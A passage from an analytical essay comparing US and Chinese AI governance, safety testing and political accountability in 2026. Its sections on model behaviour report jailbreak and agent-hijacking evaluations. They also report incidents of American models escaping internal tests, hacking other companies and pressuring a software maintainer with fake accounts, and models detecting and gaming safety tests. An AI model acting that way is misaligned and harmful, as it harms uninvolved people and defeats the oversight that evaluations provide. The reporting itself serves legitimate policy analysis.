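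A more technical case for speed is that researchers learn most about controlling AI by studying the most capable models, which can increasingly do some of the research themselves. Slowing everything down might therefore slow safety work by about as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing but present this as one of the best arguments for it. The argument is a reason not to stop frontier research altogether, but it doesn't justify hurrying, because a careful state would also build advanced models and could study each one for longer before building the next.

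### Amodei's essay and Beijing's answer

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei instead called for a slowdown for the sake of safety. ABC News reports that he also wanted the United States to keep slowing China, partly by maintaining US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Yet he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", which he called the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI.

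China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. In ABC News's account, neither reply addressed whether AI was moving too fast or whether China would slow down if others did. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, was more encouraging the same week, telling a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing.

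Amodei's proposal is hard to defend if the two countries trade places. If China had the lead and the chips, few Americans would accept a joint slowdown on condition that China kept limiting what the United States could buy. Amodei's supporters would say the cases differ because China is an autocracy. This is a serious answer, but it relies again on the stewardship claim, which Beijing rejects, and an offer to a rival has to appeal to reasons the rival accepts.

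Beijing could still have reason to accept unequal terms. Suppose that both states agree to be careful and that A, with its head start, keeps an 80 percent chance of being first. A's value is then about 0.79 and B's is 0.468, which is more than the 0.42 B would get from an all-out race with even odds. But B also has much more reason to cheat. If racing in secret still gave B a 90 percent chance of being first, it would get 0.705, so inspectors would need about an 83 percent chance of catching it in time, compared with 26 percent under equal terms. An agreement that preserves the American lead therefore needs much stricter inspection than an equal one, and China would probably be less willing to accept strict inspection on those terms.

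### Copying and monopoly

While the American and Chinese governments were preparing to talk about safety, each was accusing the other of cheating in the competition. The United States accused China of copying, and China replied that the United States was suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". Each government says its own success is earned and its rival's isn't, but both accusations are about things that have actually happened.

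The American complaint is about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, but American companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models. ABC News notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China altogether. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

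That accusation is specific, and Anthropic has account records that could support it. The claim is asymmetric, but outsiders can't yet check it because they can't inspect those records, and Anthropic has an interest in tighter export controls. Some Chinese developers have probably trained on the outputs of American models, but nobody outside the companies can say how much this contributed to China's progress or whether the Chinese government directed any of it.

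The American complaint also relies on the principle that companies shouldn't train AI on other people's work without permission. But OpenAI has opposed regulating the use of copyrighted material. Someone who would let OpenAI train on a novelist's book without asking needs a further reason to stop a Chinese company from training on OpenAI's answers. The reason may be that OpenAI's customers agree to its terms of service, while a novelist usually hasn't agreed to anything. But in that case the Chinese companies have broken a contract, which is a lesser wrong than the theft American officials describe.

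The Chinese complaint also mixes fact and interpretation. The export controls and the White House's aim of dominance are real, but the result so far is not a monopoly. American companies compete fiercely with one another, and some American companies have started using Chinese models, according to ABC News. It is hard to establish whether Washington's motive is security or commercial advantage, and it may well be both. The principle that nobody should seek dominance would also count against China's own Five-Year Plan.

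If the copying accusation is true, it weakens the argument for racing. Copying lets a company catch up cheaply but doesn't put it in front, so it is a sign that the company is following rather than trying to be first. Copying also means that each American advance helps China, so racing would give the United States a shorter lead than supporters of racing expect, at the same risk.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

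The American and Chinese leaders met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* It was the first such dialogue under Trump, though officials from the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

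The September talks in New York were part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the talks, the Americans had wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI (Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). The negotiators proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

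Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and an incident channel when Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. Such a channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital network in the other, a prompt call might keep the victim from treating the attack as deliberate. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, and neither government announced any limit on frontier development or any form of inspection. Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

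Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It says Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, as he had for years.

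What both governments reported is better established than what only one of them did:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Agreed in September, with the next meeting by November | Agreed in September, with the next round in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name for the technology | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | Still "artificial intelligence" |
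| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

The September entries come from a White House fact sheet, as Berkowitz describes it, and from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The military understanding may be real, since Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Commanders could comply by having an officer approve each AI-generated list of targets, however quickly.

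It isn't clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted the summit itself as the round, or met there without announcing it. Neither his account of Shenzhen nor Xinhua's mentions a round. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disagreements over chips and export controls remained. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

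None of this removes the incentive to race. A government would learn about accidents through an incident channel, but not about secret training runs, so a state that raced alone would still gain. Sharing test methods could reduce the danger even in a race. If it lowered the chance that mutual racing ends in catastrophe from 40 to 30 percent, each state's value would rise from 0.42 to 0.49. Rendall and colleagues therefore think joint safety research could be worthwhile even if every other form of cooperation failed.

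### What would settle it

Better evidence about China's intentions would come from changes that are hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and guessed correctly that the United States was building a bomb. A similar sign now would be if Chinese laboratories abruptly stopped publishing their strongest models and research, especially if the state also pooled the country's best chips in one project and stopped leading researchers from traveling. Relaxing safety rules for that project alone would be even stronger evidence. If China kept publishing after it had taken the lead, that would be strong evidence that it was not racing for dominance. Chinese analysts could apply the same tests to the United States, where the leading companies already keep their best models closed.

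Whether restraint could last depends on verification. Training a frontier model currently takes so many chips and so much electricity that inspectors could probably find a large undeclared project, and they could count the chips in declared ones. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make counting chips much less useful. An inspection agreement would therefore be worth more if the two governments reached it soon.

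The dialogue offers an early and fairly easy test. Each government could let the other's experts examine one large data center and check its chips against a declared number. A government that was racing in secret would have more to lose from such a visit than one that wasn't. A refusal would be only weak evidence against either government, but a public offer would give outsiders better evidence of a government's intentions than any of the three summits did.

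## Whose AI faces stricter safety checks?

"Our AI is the safest" could mean that a country has the strictest law, that its models face the hardest tests before release, or that they behave best once people use them. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own comparison. Counting the chips in a data center would help show whether a country is racing, but not how carefully its companies test the models they train there.

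### What the law requires

China has had binding national rules on generative AI for longer than the others. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must register its model with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and pass a security assessment before offering people a service that could sway public opinion. In practice, this covers nearly every general chatbot. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

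A 2024 technical standard that regulators rely on for the assessment lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", and the others cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

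This is a real check before release, but it mainly covers content. It doesn't test whether a model could break into a computer network on its own or would obey an order to stop. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, such as those it uses only in its own laboratory. Chinese officials do address catastrophic risks in a voluntary safety framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in 2025. It covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

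The EU's rules for general-purpose models are aimed more directly at catastrophe. Under the AI Act, a model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must then test the model by attacking it as a malicious user would, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale, and developers do most of the assessing themselves.

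An amendment in force since July postponed the EU's high-risk duties, which protect people such as job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the rules on catastrophic risk. But the postponed duties are the ones most likely to benefit an ordinary European, and the Commission had cited the Act as the reason to trust AI sold in Europe.

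The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers there to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. New York has passed a similar law. The federal government could still block both, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

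In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, which described these events in October, called the result a de facto licensing system.

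Forcing a company to withdraw its best models is harsher than anything the European Commission or the British government has publicly done to a frontier developer, so supporters of the American case could reasonably cite it. But outsiders can't say what rule the department was applying. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced its framework for evaluating frontier AI but was not releasing it publicly. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell how strict it is or whether the department would have treated Google or Meta as it treated Anthropic.

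The UK has no law requiring developers of frontier models to test them, so companies can decline Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise. The bill his government is passing covers cybersecurity, according to the Prime Minister's Office. It will require essential services, data centers and managed IT providers, the likely victims of AI-assisted hacking, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It puts no duties on the companies whose models might do the hacking.

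| | Binding duties for developers of frontier models | Do they cover catastrophic risk? | Who checks before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Registration, security assessment and labelling of public services | Mostly content; catastrophe appears in voluntary guidance | The company, then regulators |
| EU | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Yes | The company, sometimes with outside experts |
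| US | None in general federal law; safety plans and incident reports in California | Yes, in California | The company, and CAISI by agreement |
| UK | None specific to frontier models | No | The company, and AISI by agreement |

A Chinese official can truthfully say "our law makes companies check their AI before the public gets it", but an American official can't. The claim is therefore asymmetric, and anyone can check it by reading the two countries' laws. This gives some support to China's claim that it gives security the same weight as development, although *anquan* ("security") in these rules mostly means keeping unwanted content off the internet. The EU has the best claim to a law that makes companies guard against catastrophe, and California has a better claim than the US federal government or China.

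### Who tests, and who may publish

AISI's reputation as a tester has some basis. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models that were not yet on sale. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But AISI still depends on developers' goodwill.

AI companies may be becoming less willing to let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, so if the report was right, Anthropic either withheld a different model or later granted access. Either way, Anthropic decided whether AISI could test the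 model. A British minister can therefore cite good evidence that the UK knows how to check frontier models, but much weaker evidence that it can get access to them.

Confidentiality also limits what outsiders learn. In May 2026 journalists watched AISI staff send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon, which it had at first refused to do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. That was probably the responsible choice, but it means readers can't count the result for or against any country's AI.

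In the United States the equivalent body is CAISI. The Commerce Department now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the evaluations discussed here carry the older name. Its work with American developers rests on voluntary agreements. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, lists among its other duties assessing "adversary" systems, resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The center's scientists can still report accurate results, but their superiors want the United States to win, and they decide what the center studies and publishes.

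Since the Trump administration reorganized CAISI in June 2025, every assessment of a particular model on NIST's list of the center's publications has been of a Chinese one: two DeepSeek releases, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These assessments use American models as the standard of comparison. In December 2024, under Biden, the center's predecessor and AISI jointly published a test of OpenAI's o1 model. CAISI still tests American models under its agreements, but foreigners see far fewer of the results.

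Chinese regulators publish even less. The Cyberspace Administration lists the several hundred services that have registered, but not their test results. In 2025 China set up a national AI safety association as its counterpart to bodies like AISI, but the association is a network of existing institutes and has no comparable record of published tests.

Chinese researchers have run at least one substantial test of American models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which compared models from both countries in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It sorted results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached red, and most were yellow for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. The laboratory has a stake in Chinese AI, but its findings didn't make Chinese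 models look particularly good. The models it tested are long out of date.

Chinese testers have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers. Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT, and restrictions on Chinese customers make it harder to test them online. The shortage of Chinese evaluations of American models is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials don't care about testing. The difference in access also counts somewhat in favour of Chinese openness, because a developer that publishes its weights can't choose who examines them.

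### How the models behave

American officials' favorite figures come from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The evaluation used a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. With it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow planted malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. The announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates".

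A gap that large is hard to explain by biased testing. But those models are old, and the results of CAISI's newer tests are more mixed.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight one when the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June. CAISI tested it with 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first alone and then combined with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less useful. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, but it gave way sooner than American closed models when CAISI used an automated system to design attacks specially for it.

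It did worse on two other tests. CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with no stated malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters in place. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without whatever filters Z.ai uses in its own service, and acknowledged that testing Z.ai's service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for judging the risk from criminals, who can download the model without those filters, but less fair for judging how careful the companies are with ordinary customers.

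The samples are also small. If a model refused all 30 malicious requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Thirty requests are enough to distinguish a compliance rate of 94 percent from one of 8 percent, but not 8 percent from 3 percent.

The next test is somewhat better evidence because the UK helped with it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, tested in July just before its weights were due to become public. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.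 It finished the whole attack once in ten tries, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying any of these tasks.

Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives overall scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 76.2 percent on average for the top American models. These scores measure hacking ability rather than safety, and the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure it. Kimi K3's weaker hacking ability makes it less dangerous, but it was also more likely to help with hacking, which adds to the danger.

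A model's usefulness to criminals depends on both its capabilities and its safeguards, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a closed model can carry out half of the attacks a criminal might want, but its safeguards let through only 2 percent of criminal requests. Criminals then succeed about 1 percent of the time. If an open-weight model can carry out only a tenth of the attacks, but criminals can remove its safeguards, they succeed 10 percent of the time, so the weaker model is ten times as useful to them. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse requests, so its tests show the least help a criminal could get. The same would be true of an American open-weight model.

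When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). China's content rules did not require the delay, so Z.ai deserves some credit. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers later used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and that the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The paper also acknowledges that such a model can help people who defend computer systems.

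Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the attacks, so a sceptic could discount its comparison with Claude. The findings about GLM-5.3 are harder to dismiss, because several other testers have examined it:

- CAISI judged in September that it was the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks.
- Irregular, a security company, found that it completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models. Irregular has also worked for American developers.
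- Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation on October 30. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

Japan and the UK are American allies, but the Chinese models' weights are public, so a laboratory in Brazil or India could repeat the tests and expose any mistakes the testers made. The claim that leading Chinese models have weaker protection against misuse than leading American ones is therefore asymmetric and largely checkable. The American side of the comparison is harder to check because outsiders can test Claude only through Anthropic's service, and the company can change the model or close an account at any time.

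Part of this difference comes from one company's choice. Anthropic had announced a model with similar hacking abilities about five months before its GLM-5.3 study, and gave it first to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This supports the American argument that whoever is ahead can discover dangers early and prepare for them, but only for a leader that holds its models back, which American law didn't require Anthropic to do.

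### When American models misbehaved

Besides being misused by criminals, a model can do something harmful that nobody asked for, and on this second danger the American record in 2026 was more alarming. In July and August it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal tests and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

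AISI had its own incident that July, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who weren't involved in the hacking test it was taking. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge into accepting it. No harm resulted.

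To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model through simulated copies of the test and read its reasoning. It often decided, on bad grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the clearest case, but other companies' models did similar things.

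An official in Beijing could cite these incidents to argue that American AI is less safe than Chinese AI. The argument is better than most, since the incidents happened and outsiders know a good deal about them. But outsiders know because Hugging Face detected an intrusion and because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published accounts. A Chinese company with a similar accident might never mention it. American models are also better at hacking, so they can do more damage when they misbehave, and the same flaw in a weaker model might pass unnoticed. The incidents are strong evidence that American frontier models are not reliably under control, but only weak evidence that Chinese models are any better.

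In November, two House of Representatives committee chairmen made a claim in the other direction, warning in a joint report that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The warning is plausible, since it is possible to plant hidden behaviour in a model. But outsiders can't confirm it, because some of the evidence is in a classified annex and ordinary tests may not reveal the behaviour. It would be at least as plausible with the countries swapped, because a Chinese hospital that uses a closed American model can't examine the model's weights at all.

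### How the companies compare

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute had eight independent experts grade eight AI developers on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety plans and openness with information. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company got above a D on planning how to control AI that might surpass humans.

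The three best companies were all based in the United States or had American owners. But two other American companies scored about the same as the Chinese ones, so the claim that American AI is safer rests on three companies. The grades are also a year old, and the campaigning institute that gave them probably prefers severe marks to generous ones, though that would tend to lower every company's grade by a similar amount. The more important bias is that the method rewards companies for publishing their own plans. American companies do that partly because no federal law tells them what to do, whereas a Chinese company that satisfies its regulator in private gets little credit.

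### Safer than a rival, and safe

None of these comparisons settles whether anyone's AI is safe. A car whose brakes fail on one trip in twenty is safer than a car whose brakes fail on one trip in ten, but both are too dangerous to drive.

The AISI directors' warning to Burnham came out on November 30 as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Two days later, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explained the underlying problem, which is that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. No known method ensures it, in San Francisco or in Beijing. No government can therefore currently be sure of keeping Xi's promise that AI will always remain under human control, and this applies equally to American and British officials who promise the same.

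Models have also become better at noticing when someone is testing them. In AISI's test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

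Every test of good behaviour provides weaker evidence when models suspect they are being tested. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99 percent of the time, while an unsafe one passes 30 percent of the time if it doesn't suspect a test and always passes if it does. An outsider who starts out 50 percent confident that a model is safe should become about 77 percent confident after a pass if an unsafe model would never suspect a test, but only about 50.5 percent confident if it would suspect one 96 percent of the time. Failures are still informative, and so are tests of capability, provided the model is trying. A clean result on behaviour therefore gives officials in either country much weaker evidence of safety than it did two years ago.

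### Tests that both sides could believe

Washington and Beijing could learn much more by letting outsiders test both countries' models in the same way. CAISI tests Chinese models and publishes the results, but almost nobody publishes comparable Chinese tests of American models. American companies wouldn't have to give up their weights to allow such tests. OpenAI or Anthropic could let a team with Chinese members use its models through a server in Singapore while company staff watched, first with the safeguards on and then with them off.

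Each side would pick half of the tests, so neither could choose only those its own models do well on. The testers would run every model as ordinary customers get it and also try to strip the safeguards from the open-weight ones. They would agree beforehand to publish all the scores and leave out only details that would help an attacker. A neutral state such as India could hold the test questions so that developers couldn't train on them.

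A company could still cheat by submitting a more careful version of its model than the one it sells, though testers could catch this by later buying ordinary access and repeating some of the questions. They would have a much harder time learning about models that companies use only internally, where the worst accidents of 2026 began. For those models, each government would need inspectors inside its own companies and some reason to believe the other government's inspectors.

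Both governments could take smaller steps without waiting for an agreement. The White House could publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, without the test questions, and CAISI could publish its assessments of American models in the same format it uses for Chinese ones. The Cyberspace Administration could publish the results behind its registrations and add tests for hacking and biological weapons before a company releases its model weights abroad. Any of these steps would cause some embarrassment for the government that took it, and an outsider could reasonably give more credit to whichever government went first.

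## Whose government can be held to account for its use of AI?

Safety tests mostly measure what criminals could do with a model, or what a model might do by itself. A government can also do great harm with AI that works as intended, for example by using face-recognition software to find everyone who attended a protest. American officials argue that courts, voters and the press can check their government and can't check China's. This is the stewardship claim most likely to reflect a real asymmetry. But it combines several claims, each of which an outsider can test: that voters can remove the government, that judges rule against it, that journalists can publish what it does, and that a company can refuse to help it.

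### What the democracy indices measure

Officials and journalists mostly quote figures from V-Dem and Freedom House. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks scholars and other experts to rate several hundred features of each country's political system. Usually five or more experts rate each feature, and V-Dem combines their answers into scores from 0 to 1. Freedom House, a nonprofit in Washington, gives each country up to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties.

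Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give the V-Dem scores for 2025. The overall score combines the two in the right-hand columns:

| Country | Overall score (rank among 179) | Elections and political freedoms | Courts, legislature and rule of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 (9th) | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Germany | 0.78 (15th) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| UK | 0.69 (30th) | 0.77 | 0.90 |
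| Italy | 0.64 (37th) | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| US | 0.57 (51st) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Hungary | 0.32 (94th) | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| China | 0.04 (171st) | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, Hungary 65 and China 9, and EU countries average 90. China's score for political rights is minus 2 out of 40, which is possible because Freedom House deducts points from governments that deliberately change a region's ethnic makeup.

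The last column of the table is the most relevant to misuse of AI, and there the United States is closer to Hungary than to the UK. If power over AI should go to the government with the strongest legal checks, Germany has the best claim.

The American scores are also falling. V-Dem's overall figure dropped from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, and only 36 of its 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a bigger fall. Freedom House took off 3 points for the same year and has taken off 12 since 2005. Much of the V-Dem fall came from Congress, whose score for restraining the president went from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts went from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote. The UK's scores are falling too, which complicates Burnham's case that elected governments should shape AI, though Britain starts from a higher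 level.

Chinese officials reject rankings like these. The State Council's 2021 white paper *China: Democracy That Works* argues that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic, rather than a few outsiders. Both organizations are Western, and their experts may share Western assumptions about what matters. But Freedom House derived its questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which a Chinese diplomat, P. C. Chang, helped draft for the government that the Communists overthrew a year later. And an organization trying to flatter Washington wouldn't have marked the United States down so sharply.

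There is better reason to doubt the reported decline in democracy than the gap between the United States and China. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators complained of "inflated language" and said the report overstated the worldwide decline. But they stood by the data and called the American fall "the big story". The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that experts may have become gloomier, since more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, show little global decline. Such gloom could exaggerate the American fall, but it could hardly explain the 0.53 gap with China.

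China appears to do better than the United States if each country's own people are the judges. But even sincere satisfaction wouldn't show that people could stop an abuse, which is what the American claim is about. Surveys have found that more than 90 percent of Chinese citizens are satisfied with their central government, while roughly seven in ten Americans are dissatisfied with how their democracy works, according to Pew Research Center. Chinese citizens also have reasons to be careful with pollsters. When Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick questioned them in a way that concealed each person's answer, support for the Party fell from over 90 percent to between 50 and 70 percent.

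### What the Party has put in writing

Nobody needs an index to establish the main differences, because Chinese leaders have written them into law and Party documents.

Article 1 of China's constitution makes the Communist Party's leadership the defining feature of the political system and forbids anyone to damage that system. Citizens vote directly only for township and county congresses, which choose the higher ones. In 2023 the national legislature gave Xi Jinping a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none. Chinese officials argue that the Party serves the people so well that nobody should want to replace it, and they don't claim that voters could have done so.

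The premise "our voters can remove the government" holds for the United States, where the party holding the White House lost it at each of the last three presidential elections. It fails for China, as even a Chinese lawyer loyal to the Party could confirm from the constitution. American elections do have problems. Freedom House reports that three states redrew their congressional districts in 2025, at Trump's request, to win about seven more Republican seats, and that California answered with a map meant to add five Democratic ones. A federal court blocked Trump's order imposing new national rules on voting. V-Dem's next scores will cover the midterm elections of November 2026, which will be a much better test of American elections than anything in the 2025 data.

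The wording on courts in China's constitution looks more like a mirror claim. It says courts should decide cases free from interference by government bodies, organizations or individuals, and an American judge could say much the same about US courts. But Zhou Qiang, then China's top judge, told the courts in 2017 to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. Chinese citizens sue local officials and sometimes win, but they can't ask a court to strike down a national law, and no court can overrule the Party's leadership.

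American judges often overrule the president. The Trump administration has faced hundreds of lawsuits and lost many of them in the lower courts. Freedom House adds that the administration often got emergency relief from the Supreme Court, which let policies stay in force until a final ruling. A program that turns out to be illegal can therefore run for a year or more. Nord and colleagues report that the administration has refused to follow some court orders, and courts can't remain a check on power if that happens often.

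The Party's clearest statement on the press is a 2013 directive known as Document No. 9, which told officials to guard against Western ideas including independent journalism, constitutional democracy and judicial independence. The directive was secret, but a Beijing court more or less confirmed it was genuine by jailing the journalist Gao Yu in 2015 for leaking it. In 2016 Xi told state news organizations that they must bear the Party's surname. Freedom House reports that in September 2025 a court sentenced the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan to four years in prison, soon after she finished an earlier term.

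American journalists work under more pressure than they used to. Trump has sued The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, federal regulators have investigated broadcasters, and some media companies have settled cases on terms that suited him. V-Dem's score for free expression in the United States fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. But reporters still publish damaging stories about the government's use of AI, and much of what outsiders know about American surveillance comes from their work.

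On elections, courts and the press, the American claim is asymmetric and easy to check. Chinese officials dispute whether the American arrangements are good, but not that China lacks them.

### Surveillance and the remedies against it

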